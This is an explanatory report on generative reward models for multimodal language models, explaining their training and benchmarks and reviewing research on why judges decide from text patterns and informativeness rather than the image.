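# Generative reward models for multimodal language models, and why they can judge from the text instead of the image

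## What is a generative reward model for images and text?

A multimodal language model (MLLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text as input. The ones discussed here answer in text unless stated otherwise. Developers train MLLMs partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, the answer receives a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. A reward model supplies the reward by scoring or comparing answers. A generative reward model writes its assessment as text before it gives a score or a preference. A judge is any model used to score or compare answers, whether or not its verdict becomes a reward.

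People can also give these verdicts, but they are slow and expensive. In *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) offered expert annotators $250 an hour. A training run needs verdicts on several answers to each of many thousands of prompts. In mathematics, a program can often compare the final answer with a known solution, but no such program can check a free-form description of a photograph. Annotators therefore label a limited number of answers, and a reward model trained on those labels judges the rest. Developers also use judges to filter training data and select outputs (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026, *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*).

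Just selecting among a model's answers can change results a good deal. In *VL-RewardBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) had a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, write eight answers to each question in MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with images. When GPT-4o picked among the eight, accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%, though some of the gain may come from GPT-4o's own ability to solve the questions.

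### One photograph and two answers

A judge receives an image, a question and either one or two answers. It returns a score for a single answer or a preference between two. This report uses the following example throughout.

A photograph shows three mugs on a kitchen table, and the question is how many mugs there are. Answer A is "Three mugs." Answer B is "There are four ceramic mugs on the wooden table, set out in a row as if for breakfast, with steam rising from the one nearest the window." Answer B is better written, but its count is wrong.

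A verdict is grounded if it depends on what the image shows. A grounded judge might write:

> There is a blue mug on the left, a white one beside the kettle and a green one near the edge of the table, which makes three. Answer A gives the right number. Answer B gives four, and its extra description does not make up for the wrong count. Answer A is better.

A lazy judge might write:

> Both answers address the question. Answer A is very short. Answer B gives a number and describes the material, the arrangement and the setting, so it is more informative. Answer B is better.

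The second assessment could have been written without the photograph. It relies on language priors, which are expectations, drawn from text alone, about what is likely to be true or well said. Lazy judging means reaching a verdict from such priors without checking fine visual details. Lazy judging is not always this easy to spot. A lazy judge could also copy the number from Answer B and write "the image shows four mugs", which would look like an observation. A judge that does use the photograph can miscount as well. That is a perceptual error, a false statement about what the image shows, and it may look exactly like the copied number in the written assessment.

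### Scalar reward models

The older design writes nothing. Developers take an MLLM and add a small output layer that produces a single number, $r(x,y)$, where $x$ is the image together with the question and $y$ is the answer. The training data are pairs in which annotators preferred one answer, $y_w$, to another, $y_l$. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, turns the difference between two scores into a probability that the first answer wins:

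$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimizes the average negative logarithm of that probability over the dataset $D$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose annotators preferred "Three mugs." If the model gives both answers the same score, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the short answer scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore adjusts the model most for pairs it still ranks in the wrong order.

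The loss depends only on the difference between the scores within a pair. Adding the same constant to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change the loss, so a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning from one prompt to the next, as Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*. The image enters the loss only as part of $x$. The loss falls whenever the scores separate preferred from rejected answers, however the model produces those scores, so a text-only shortcut (a pattern in the wording that predicts the preferred answer without the image) can work as well as counting mugs.

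*InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* and *BaseReward* (both 2025) describe scalar models, and Skywork-VL-Reward (2025) is another. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) presents a four-billion-parameter model that scores several answers in one pass. Of these groups, Li and colleagues train the fewest parameters. They freeze the MLLM and train only a linear layer on its internal states, with 2,048 parameters in the smallest case. Their preferred answers are captions from the web, and most of their rejected answers are the same captions with a fact altered, such as the colour of a fence.

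### Generative reward models

A generative reward model keeps the MLLM's ability to write. Its prompt contains the image, the question, both answers and an instruction to compare them. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *MSRL*, give the simplest way to train one:

$$\mathcal{L}_g = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\phi(w = l \mid s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the whole prompt, $l$ is the annotators' label ("A" or "B"), and $\pi_\phi(w = l \mid s)$ is the probability that the model produces that label as its verdict $w$. This is ordinary next-word training applied to one word. Newer versions write their reasoning in one marked section and then their verdict in another. Any capable MLLM can also be prompted to judge without further training, and most published figures for GPT and Gemini judges come from this kind of prompting. Models trained specifically to judge include R1-Reward and UnifiedReward-Think,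 both from 2025, and the MSRL models of 2026. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) adds an intermediate class of "semi-scalar" models, which write a critique and then attach a number to it.

A written assessment gives a person something to inspect, and reasoning before the verdict might improve the verdict. But the generative format alone seems to help little. For *MSRL*, Wang and colleagues trained a scalar model and a plain generative model from the same base model on the same preference data. On VL-RewardBench, a test described below, the scalar model scored slightly higher at four billion parameters (61.2% against 60.5%), and the generative model scored higher at eight billion (66.6% against 64.3%). Li and colleagues report a wider gap for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, which scored 64.6% on Multimodal RewardBench 2 as a prompted judge and 59.9% with their linear layer. However, they trained that layer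 on altered captions, without human preferences, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the format from that of the training. It also doesn't account for computation. The scalar model needs one pass per answer, while the judge has to generate a judgment, and in this test it did so twice, once for each order of the answers.

### How a judge learns from labelled preferences

UnifiedReward-Think shows the usual recipe. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, train it in three stages:

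1. GPT-4o writes out its reasoning on a small set of labelled pairs. The developers keep the cases in which its verdict matches the label, and the new judge learns to imitate them. This teaches the format.
2. The judge then works through a much larger labelled collection. The developers keep the assessments that end in the right verdict and train the judge on those.
3. The pairs that the judge got wrong go into reinforcement learning with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that compares each output's reward with the rewards of other outputs for the same prompt.

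In the third stage the judge is itself the policy. For each pair it writes a group of $N$ assessments. Each assessment earns one point if it has the required format and one point if its verdict matches the label. GRPO then computes an advantage for assessment $i$, its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}^{(i)} = \frac{R^{(i)} - \operatorname{mean}\big(R^{(1)},\dots,R^{(N)}\big)}{\operatorname{std}\big(R^{(1)},\dots,R^{(N)}\big)}$$

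Suppose the model writes eight assessments of the mug pair, all in the right format, and five correctly choose "Three mugs." Those five get a reward of 2 and the other three get 1. The mean is 1.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each correct assessment has an advantage of about +0.77 and each wrong one about −1.29. The update makes correct assessments more probable and wrong ones less probable, and a clipping rule limits how far each step can move the model. If all eight assessments agree and have the right format, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the pair.

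The reward depends on the format and the final verdict, so a correctly formatted assessment that describes the photograph wrongly, or not at all, still receives the full reward if it ends with the right letter. In UnifiedReward-Think, Wang and colleagues address part of this problem, reasoning that does not fit the verdict. They have the judge score each answer on several dimensions, such as factual correctness and clarity, and derive the verdict from the totals. This makes the verdict consistent with the scores but does not ensure that the scores are based on the image.

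A generative reward model can improve on an image benchmark through training that involves no images. In *MSRL*, Wang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, first on 400,000 text-only preference pairs with the image-processing part of the model frozen, then on 20,000 pairs with captions in place of the pictures, and finally on 20,000 pairs with the pictures themselves. The model reached 75.9% on VL-RewardBench. It reached 68.8% without the text-only stage and 72.6% without the final stage, so the text-only stage contributed more. This doesn't mean that the finished model ignores images when it judges, since skill at weighing arguments is useful in any medium.

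### Three benchmarks and the current scores

Researchers test a judge on pairs of answers where people have already decided which is better. The judge's accuracy is the share of pairs where it picks the same answer they did.

VL-RewardBench contains 1,250 pairs: 183 general requests, 749 questions that test for hallucination (claims about things the image does not show) and 318 reasoning problems. For the first two groups, Li and colleagues kept only pairs that four small MLLMs all misjudged, then had people check the labels. This selection explains why Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four, scored 28.3%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It also makes the pairs unrepresentative. On randomly drawn pairs with the same mix of tasks, the Gemini models of 2024 scored above 95%. Each judge sees a pair five times in random order, and the majority verdict counts. Because hallucination questions make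 up 60% of the set, the benchmark has two scores, overall accuracy and a macro average that weights the three groups equally. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* reports 65.8% on the first and 70.0% on the second. In sixty of the pairs, the deciding error is a counting mistake, as in the mug example. Qwen2-VL-7B misjudged 74.1% of those, and the 72-billion-parameter version misjudged 55.9%.

Multimodal RewardBench is larger and broader. Its 5,211 pairs cover general correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and visual question answering. Yasunaga and colleagues had three experts examine each of the longer answers and used existing answer keys for most of the rest. The two answers appear in random order, and guessing gets 50% right. The public release leaves out 500 pairs for licensing reasons.

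*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (MMRB2; Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) has four tasks of 1,000 answer pairs each. Three concern the quality of generated images, including mixed sequences of text and pictures. Only the fourth, multimodal reasoning, resembles the mug case, though some of its answers contain sketches. In that task, the preferred answer is correct and three annotators all accepted its reasoning, while the rejected answer has a wrong result or seriously faulty reasoning. Each judge sees every pair in both orders and both verdicts count, so a judge that always chose the first answer would score 50%.

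The table gives accuracies in per cent. The first two columns come from the *MSRL* paper by Wang and colleagues, and the last two from Hu and colleagues.

| Judge | VL-RewardBench (macro) | Multimodal RewardBench | MMRB2, all tasks | MMRB2, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.4 | 91.1 | 76.3 | 79.5 |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 72.2 | 70.2 |
| GPT-4o | 62.4 | 74.9 | 59.7 | 51.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.7 | 73.5 | 59.3 | 54.6 |
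| MSRL 8B, majority of 16 votes | 77.5 | 81.3 | – | – |
| People | not measured | not measured | over 90 | not reported separately |

Gemini 3 Pro dates from November 2025, so newer frontier models may well do better. The figures for Multimodal RewardBench are means of four category scores, not the share of all pairs judged correctly, so they are hard to compare with the 72% that the best judges reached in early 2025. Published scores in general need some care, because *DT2IT-MRM* reports inconsistent metrics for several models and critical flaws in the original results for R1-Reward. The human figure for MMRB2 is also somewhat inflated, because Hu and colleagues discarded about half of the candidate pairs in the three image-generation tasks, including those on which annotators disagreed strongly. Agreement on the remaining pairs was 95.6%.

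Accuracy on these benchmarks sometimes predicts how well a judge selects answers. Li and colleagues found that judges with higher scores on VL-RewardBench were also better at picking among eight answers to MMMU-Pro questions, with correlations above 0.9 across six judges. This did not hold for the scalar models in a 2026 paper by Li and colleagues. Two of their linear layers, trained on different halves of the same altered captions, had similar benchmark accuracy but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucinations. Retraining a layer on the policy's own mistakes made it better at selecting captions free of invented objects but worse on every reward benchmark.

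A high score also doesn't show that the judge used the image. If the long answer had said three mugs and the short one four, the judge that ignored the image would have written the same assessment, praised the same detail and been right. Some benchmark pairs can be judged correctly without the image. In the bias questions of Multimodal RewardBench, a photograph shows a person and the question is, for instance, whether that person is rich or poor. The preferred answer is always "unclear", so a judge could get all 508 pairs right without the photographs. Khanbayov and Kurban state formally that for every level of accuracy there is a possible judge whose verdicts do not respond to the image. A low score doesn't show that the judge ignored the image either, since a judge that counted the mugs perfectly and always chose the wrong answer would depend entirely on the image and have an accuracy of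 zero.

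## How does preference data teach a reward model to ignore the image?

The preference pairs a reward model trains on determine whether it learns to check answers against the image or to recognise a certain kind of sentence. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied this by training reward models on one preference dataset at a time and testing them on others. Their models were scalar, but training gives a judge that writes its assessment much the same incentive.

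### Training on one dataset and testing on another

The three datasets all contain questions about images and requests to describe them, but their developers produced the preferences in different ways. For VLFeedback, GPT-4V rated four answers to each of about 79,000 training prompts. For POVID, the developers inserted false statements into about 16,000 correct answers to make the rejected ones. For RLHF-V, people corrected errors in about 5,000 model-written answers.

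Li and colleagues built each reward model on InternVL2-8B, an open MLLM. They trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss for one pass through the data and kept the image encoder frozen. No test image appeared in the training data. The table gives the accuracies in per cent.

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
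| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

Reward models averaged 91.4% accuracy on the dataset they were trained on and 68.1% on the others. The model trained on POVID judged every POVID test pair correctly but did slightly worse than guessing on RLHF-V. Dataset size explains little of the drop. A model trained on only 3,000 VLFeedback prompts averaged 78.8% on the other two datasets, compared with 79.3% for one trained on all 79,000. The POVID model averaged 53.9% on the datasets it wasn't trained on, despite having five times as many training prompts as the smaller VLFeedback model.

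Accuracy can fall on a new dataset for many reasons, including different standards among annotators, so Li and colleagues removed the images and measured accuracy again on the dataset each model was trained on. Models trained and tested without images lost 1.2 points on average. Those trained without images but tested with them lost 1.4 points, and those trained with images but tested without them lost 2.8. On POVID, where the task is to tell which answer contains a false statement about a photograph, a model that never received an image reached 99.5% accuracy.

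A reward model can sometimes judge an answer correctly from the text alone. An answer that contradicts itself or ignores the question is bad whatever the image shows, and a model that learned to spot such answers should do well on all three datasets. But the text-only models transferred poorly too, which suggests that much of what they had learned was specific to one dataset.

Policy training had shown an earlier sign of this. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Bunny, a three-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 multimodal preference pairs, once with the images and once without. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The version trained without images did about as well on MMHalBench, a test of hallucination, and perhaps slightly better.

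### Measuring reliance on the shortcut

Removing the images shows that text is nearly sufficient on the home dataset. It doesn't show how far a model trained with images depends on the same text patterns elsewhere. For that, Li and colleagues define Shortcut-Failure Degradation, which they compute in three steps:

1. They train a text-only model on the same dataset, from the same starting weights as the ordinary model.
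2. They run the text-only model on a test set from a different dataset and divide the pairs into those it judges correctly and those it gets wrong.
3. They run the ordinary model, with images, on both groups and subtract its accuracy on the second group from its accuracy on the first.

Suppose the text-only model is right on 600 of 1,000 pairs. If the ordinary model judges 540 of those 600 correctly (90%) and 200 of the other 400 (50%), the degradation is 40 points. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the degradation would be about zero. Across the six transfers, the degradation averaged 39.5 points and ranged from 14.2 to 57.5.

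Part of that gap could arise without any shortcut. Pairs with wrong labels or two nearly equal answers are hard for every model, so they tend to end up in the second group. However, a different training method, described below, reduced the gap in all six transfers, so the difficulty of the pairs can't explain the whole gap.

### Where the shortcuts come from

In POVID, the inserted errors often add description that the question did not ask for, so a model can learn that irrelevant description marks the bad answer. In the mug example, this rule would correctly choose "Three mugs." over the longer answer, but it would still choose the short answer if that one said four and the long one said three. In one case of this kind, Li and colleagues slightly reworded both answers to a POVID question, and neither the text-only model nor the ordinary model then scored the correct answer higher.

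Length is the simplest pattern. The preferred answer is longer in 31.5% of POVID's training pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback's and 67.8% of RLHF-V's. A model that learned from POVID to choose the shorter answer would therefore be wrong on about two thirds of the RLHF-V pairs, which may help explain the 47.8% in the table. But length is only part of the explanation. When Li and colleagues balanced the test sets so that the preferred answer was longer as often as it was shorter, the text-only models' accuracy on their home datasets fell only slightly.

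If people usually prefer one model's answers, a reward model can also learn to recognise that model's style. In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found strong evidence of this in EmoPrefer, a dataset in which people choose between two descriptions of the emotions in a video, each written by a different model. The descriptions came from seven models, whose win rates ranged from 32% to 79%. A simple classifier based on word frequencies identified which model wrote a description 99.5% of the time.

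Yang and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression on only the lengths of the two descriptions and the names of the models that wrote them. It scored 65.8 on a measure where guessing gives about 50. A seven-billion-parameter judge trained on the video frames, sound and text scored 66.8. When the two descriptions had similar lengths, the scores were 64.4 and 65.3, respectively. In 552 pairs, people had preferred the description from the model with the lower win rate, but the trained judges still chose the description from the model with the higher win rate 63% to 80% of the time.

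A generative judge that Yang and colleagues trained to write out its reasoning followed the usual winner less often, in 59% of those pairs, but its overall score dropped to 59.7. Qwen2.5-Omni, which had no training on the labels, followed the usual winner in 64%, so a judge can have such a preference before anyone trains it to judge. Each label in this dataset came from one person, and some of those people may have chosen by style themselves.

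A difference in authorship can even reverse what a reward model is supposed to learn. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li and colleagues, a different group, trained a linear layer to prefer human captions to a model's captions of the same images. The layer scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, worse than guessing, and tended to choose captions with more invented objects. Training on captions with one altered word worked much better, so inserting an error need not give an answer a recognisable style if the rest of it stays the same.

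*DT2IT-MRM* tries to remove differences in style between the answers in a pair by having one randomly chosen model write all the candidate answers to a prompt. GPT-5.2 then scores them using a reference answer. Reward models trained on the resulting pairs judged 77.5% to 78.9% of the pairs in three benchmarks correctly, compared with 65.9% to 73.2% for models trained on equally large samples of four existing datasets. The reference answers should also make the labels more reliable, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of style. Some differences in authorship also remain, because another model writes the better answer when all the candidates are poor.

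### Why text patterns win during training

These patterns would matter less if a model learned visual detail just as quickly. The Bradley-Terry loss gives an advantage to whatever it learns first. If $\Delta$ is the score of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, the slope of the loss is

$$\frac{d}{d\Delta}\big[-\log\sigma(\Delta)\big] = -\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has a size of 0.5 when the two answers have equal scores and about 0.05 when the preferred answer leads by three points. Once a text pattern has produced that lead, the pair has about a tenth of its former influence on training, and learning to count the mugs would barely reduce the loss. Generative judges trained with GRPO similarly learn nothing more from a pair once a shortcut brings every assessment to the right verdict.

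Li and colleagues suggest that reward models learn text patterns first because an image contains far more fine detail than a short answer. To test this, they varied how many sections the model could divide an image into, since more sections make small details easier to pick up. Accuracy on the home datasets stayed about the same. It generally rose on the others, except for the model trained on VLFeedback, which already transferred fairly well. The gains were modest, and going from six sections to twelve hardly changed the Shortcut-Failure Degradation.

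*Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) offers more direct evidence, though it concerns policies rather than reward models. Its task requires a model to find an unnamed target in a scene before answering a question about coordinates. Reinforcement learning raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy at finding the target from 42.5% to 87.5%. When a caption that answered the training question was added, the model could earn the reward without using the images, and the gain shrank by nearly two thirds. The images, rewards and training budget were the same in both cases.

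### Giving more weight to pairs where the shortcut fails

The repair that Li and colleagues propose uses the text-only model as a detector. They train two reward models side by side from the same starting weights, one with the images and one without. For each pair $i$, let $\mathcal{L}_i$ be the loss of the model with images and $\mathcal{L}_{t,i}$ the loss of the text-only model. The weight of the pair, which they call the Shortcut-Failure Coefficient, is

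$$w_i = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{t,i}}{\mathcal{L}_i + \mathcal{L}_{t,i}}$$

and the model with images then minimizes the weighted average

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sa}} = \mathbb{E}_i\big[w_i\,\mathcal{L}_i\big]$$

Training treats each $w_i$ as a fixed number, so the model can't reduce its loss by manipulating the weights.

Suppose the model with images has no preference yet on two pairs, so its loss on each is 0.69. On the first pair, the text-only model already scores the preferred answer three points higher than the other answer, so its loss is 0.05 and the pair's weight is 0.07. On the second pair, the text-only model scores the preferred answer two points lower, so its loss is 2.13 and the pair's weight is 0.75. The second pair now counts more than eleven times as much as the first.

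Li and colleagues also give a reason, from information theory, for choosing this ratio. Suppose both models were fully trained, so that their losses measured the uncertainty that remains about the label. Let $\rho$ be the share of the uncertainty left by the text that the image removes. The weight then becomes

$$w \approx \frac{1}{2-\rho}$$

The weight is 0.5 if the image adds nothing and 1 if the image determines which response is better. In training, weights can fall well below 0.5, as in the first pair above, because the text-only model may do better on a pair than the model with images.

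Reweighting raised the eight-billion-parameter model's mean accuracy on the other datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%, while its accuracy on the home datasets fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. The gains on the other datasets were smaller for the smaller models, at 6.8 points for four billion parameters and 6.4 for two billion. The developers discard the text-only model after training, so scoring an answer takes no more computation than before.

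The reweighted models were also better at choosing among answers. Li and colleagues had InternVL2-8B write 64 answers to each question in three tests, had a reward model pick one, and used GPT-4o to grade it. On MM-Vet, a test of several visual skills, the score was 43.4 without selection, 39.9 with the ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V, and 44.5 with the reweighted one. Reweighting improved the score in all nine combinations of training set and test, though sometimes only slightly. With VLFeedback, for example, the score on a hallucination test rose from 3.70 to 3.74. GPT-4o, which graded all the answers, may have language priors too.

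Reweighting can only emphasise pairs that the dataset already contains. A text-only model gets 99.5% of the POVID test pairs right, failing on about two in 400. If the training pairs are similar, very few of them require the image. Reweighting also doesn't distinguish misleading text patterns from good reasons found in the text, so it gives less weight to a pair in which one answer plainly ignores the question. It may give more weight to wrongly labelled pairs, because a text-only model tends to fail on them. The image encoder stays frozen, so reweighting doesn't improve it. Even with reweighting, accuracy was almost 12 points lower on the other datasets than on test pairs from the training dataset.

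Reweighting can't create comparisons that require the image, but adding new pairs can. For *mDPO*, Wang and colleagues added comparisons in which the question and answer stay the same and only the image changes, with a cropped image as the worse match. Because the text is identical on both sides, it can't reveal the label. With Bunny, the share of responses that mentioned absent objects fell from 44.3% under ordinary DPO to 27.0%. The method also included a term that keeps preferred answers from becoming less probable, so the new comparisons may not account for all of the improvement. On another test, the descriptions also covered fewer of the objects that were present, 67.4% compared with 74.1% under ordinary DPO.

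### Why text-only data can still help

*BaseReward* found that preference data without any images can improve a multimodal reward model, which seems odd given how much damage text patterns do. Its developers trained a scalar model, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, separately on more than ten datasets, some multimodal and some text-only. The table shows accuracies in per cent for the seven datasets they judged useful and analysed by type of question. The last two columns are categories of Multimodal RewardBench.

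| Training data | Type | VL-RewardBench, hallucination | Visual questions | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | multimodal | 92.4 | 79.5 | 81.7 |
| MMPR | multimodal | 95.5 | 84.0 | 97.7 |
| R1-Reward data | multimodal | 78.4 | 84.1 | 38.2 |
| Ultra-Hard | text-only | 62.6 | 85.8 | 60.2 |
| Olmo-2 | text-only | 57.6 | 85.6 | 85.4 |
| Tulu-3 | text-only | 60.4 | 83.0 | 94.7 |
| Other text data | text-only | 61.6 | 83.8 | 82.5 |

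Reward models trained on text-only datasets scored 68.5% to 71.4% overall on Multimodal RewardBench, and those trained on multimodal datasets scored 65.3% to 69.8%. The developers credit the safety and mathematics material in the text data for its results, although the model trained on MMPR, a multimodal dataset, scored highest on safety. On hallucination, where a judge has to notice claims that the image contradicts, every model trained on text-only data scored at least 15 points lower than every model trained on multimodal data.

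*DT2IT-MRM* points out that the published scores of the final BaseReward model are inconsistent and that outsiders can't reproduce them, because the model isn't public and not all of its data is. The model's three group scores on VL-RewardBench imply an overall accuracy of about 86%, but the BaseReward paper reports 82.2%. The high hallucination scores of models trained on the multimodal datasets also don't prove that these models check the image, since a style of error shared by the training pairs and the benchmark would produce the same effect.

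The *MSRL* experiments suggest something similar. They train a generative judge first on text, then on captions and finally on images. Leaving out the text stage lowered the eight-billion-parameter version's score by 12.7 points on VL-RewardBench's general requests, but by only 4.8 on hallucination and 4.0 on reasoning. When Wang and colleagues removed that stage, they also removed the judge's initial training in writing assessments, so the drops don't come from the missing preference data alone.

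The pattern is less clear at four billion parameters. The full method beat an ordinary generative model of that size by 15.1 points on hallucination and 5.8 on general requests, whereas at eight billion the gains were 3.7 and 18.2. Wang and colleagues don't break down the smaller model's results by stage, so it is unclear how much of its gain on hallucination came from text-only training. The claim that such training helps with everything except perception is therefore too simple.

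Still, the two sets of findings are compatible. In a text-only preference pair, the question and answers contain everything needed to decide which answer is better, so a model that learns from the wording is learning the right thing. In a POVID pair, the photograph determines which answer is true, but the model can predict the label from the wording alone. Pairs like these can teach a model that it doesn't need the photograph when it has one, which text-only pairs don't do. Freezing the image encoder during the text stage, as in *MSRL*, also protects part of what the model had already learned about images. The table fits this account, since models with no images in their preference training scored 83% to 86% on judging visual questions.

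The benchmarks also combine several skills, so a judge can improve at following an argument or recognising an unsafe answer without getting better at checking a photograph. Wang and colleagues replaced the images in VL-RewardBench with captions written by GPT-5 and tested their eight-billion-parameter judge after the caption stage. It scored between 73.8% and 75.5%, depending on the mix of training data, while the finished judge scored 75.9% with the real images. Much of the benchmark therefore tests how well a judge reasons from a good description.

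Policies can also improve on general benchmarks without improving in visual skill. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, a three-billion-parameter model trained without images gained about half as much on benchmarks as one trained with images, and a seven-billion-parameter model gained nearly four fifths as much. But training with grey rectangles in place of the scenes produced essentially no improvement at finding an unnamed target, even when the model was tested with the real images.

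## Do judges prefer the more detailed answer when the image contradicts it?

In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) prompted ordinary MLLMs to choose between two answers to a question about an image. The judges often chose the more informative answer even when it conflicted with the image, as the lazy judge does with the four mugs. Zou and colleagues call this informativeness bias, and define an informative answer as one that goes beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts, context or examples.

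Zou and colleagues tested GPT-4o, two Gemini 2.5 models and five open models on two benchmarks, MLLM-as-a-Judge and VL-RewardBench. The first has 7,756 pairs of answers, written by six MLLMs, about images from 14 datasets. The second has deliberately difficult pairs. Before testing, the researchers corrected preference labels that they considered wrong. In one pair, annotators had preferred an answer that counted 27 flags along a street to one that said there were too many to count, although the photograph shows far more than 27. Such corrections are reasonable, but they can raise the measured bias because they add pairs in which the more specific answer is worse.

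### How much the image adds

The Image Reliance Score (IRS) is a judge's accuracy with the image minus its accuracy without it. For a judge $f$, a question $Q$, an image $I$, the answer $y_w$ that people preferred and the other answer $y_l$,

$$\text{IRS} = \Pr\big[f(Q,I,y_w,y_l)=y_w\big] - \Pr\big[f(Q,y_w,y_l)=y_w\big]$$

The table gives the accuracies in per cent and the score in percentage points.

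| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with image | Without | IRS | VL-RewardBench, with image | Without | IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 65.5 | 1.0 | 61.1 | 57.9 | 3.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 66.9 | 64.9 | 2.0 | 56.3 | 53.7 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.3 | 62.5 | 2.8 | 59.5 | 55.4 | 4.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.2 | 53.3 | 2.9 | 44.8 | 42.6 | 2.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.0 | 60.0 | −1.0 | 48.8 | 46.3 | 2.5 |
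| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4 | 65.5 | −0.1 | 56.0 | 54.1 | 1.9 |

The image added less than 3 points on the first benchmark and less than 5 on the second. Two of the judges did slightly better on MLLM-as-a-Judge without the image.

### Measuring informativeness bias

To find out what the judges were responding to, Zou and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the more informative answer in each pair. They gave it the question and both answers but not the image, and told it to consider helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail but ignore correctness. On 100 pairs from each benchmark, its choices matched those of human annotators 91% and 94% of the time.

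These labels divide each benchmark into two groups. Let $\text{Acc}_{+}$ be the judge's accuracy on pairs in which people preferred the more informative answer, and $\text{Acc}_{-}$ its accuracy on pairs in which they preferred the less informative one. The mug pair belongs to the second group. Informativeness bias is the difference:

$$\text{IB} = \text{Acc}_{+} - \text{Acc}_{-}$$

On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o was right on 85.3% of the first group and 26.3% of the second, a bias of 59.0 points. Gemini-2.5-Flash had a bias of 40.6 points on that benchmark and 31.6 on VL-RewardBench. GPT-4o, Llama-3.2-Vision-90B and LLaVA-1.6-34B each had a bias of over 50 points on both. Zou and colleagues say the bias is over 50 points for every judge except Gemini, but their detailed results for MLLM-as-a-Judge show two more exceptions, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B at 47.1 and Phi-4-multimodal at 29.5.

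GPT-4o scored about 25% on the second group, so it must have systematically favoured the answers that people rejected. If that group were only harder, accuracy would fall towards 50%, not below it. Based on the two accuracies and the group sizes, GPT-4o chose the more informative answer in roughly 82% of pairs, while people chose it in 68%.

The image may not have contradicted the rejected answer in all of these pairs. Zou and colleagues assume that whenever people preferred the less informative answer, they did so because it was more correct, but people may also have preferred it for being concise or to the point. The judging prompt asks for depth and detail as well as accuracy, so a judge that rewards detail is partly following instructions. However, the annotators worked from the same criteria and gave detail less weight.

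### Is it just a preference for length?

Informative answers are usually longer, and length is already a misleading pattern in training data. Zou and colleagues therefore computed the same kind of difference for length, comparing pairs in which people preferred the longer answer with pairs in which they preferred the shorter one. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, this length bias was 32.9 points for GPT-4o, 26.7 for Llama-3.2-Vision-90B and 9.9 for Gemini-2.5-Flash, well below each model's informativeness bias.

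To remove the difference in length, the researchers then had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair with repetition and wordier phrasing, without adding information, and kept the pairs whose lengths ended up within five words of each other. The informativeness bias of Llama-3.2-Vision-90B fell from 52.9 to 40.2 points on MLLM-as-a-Judge and from 55.4 to 39.1 on VL-RewardBench. For GPT-4o, it fell from 59.0 to 44.6 and from 58.6 to 45.5 on the same benchmarks. Length therefore accounts for some of the bias, but most of it remains.

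The padding may have kept the remaining figure too high. The padded answer was usually the less informative one, and repetition makes an answer worse, so a judge that scores repetitive answers lower would appear biased towards the more informative answer.

A different experiment avoids this problem. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 MLLMs rate single answers to questions about images, with and without an accompanying explanation. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers presented alone, 45.5% of those accompanied by text with no specific content, and only 29.7% of those accompanied by a plausible justification. Adding text helped a wrong answer only when the text gave specific support for it.

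### Judges that can answer the question themselves

A judge might choose the wrong answer because it can't read the image. To test this, Zou and colleagues asked the judges the benchmark questions directly. Phi-4-multimodal correctly described a cat lying on a black laptop, but as a judge it preferred a description with a silver laptop and praised that detail. GPT-4o correctly read the title at the top of the left page of a book when asked what was written there. But when it judged two answers to the same question, it placed that title on the right page and chose the longer, wrong answer.

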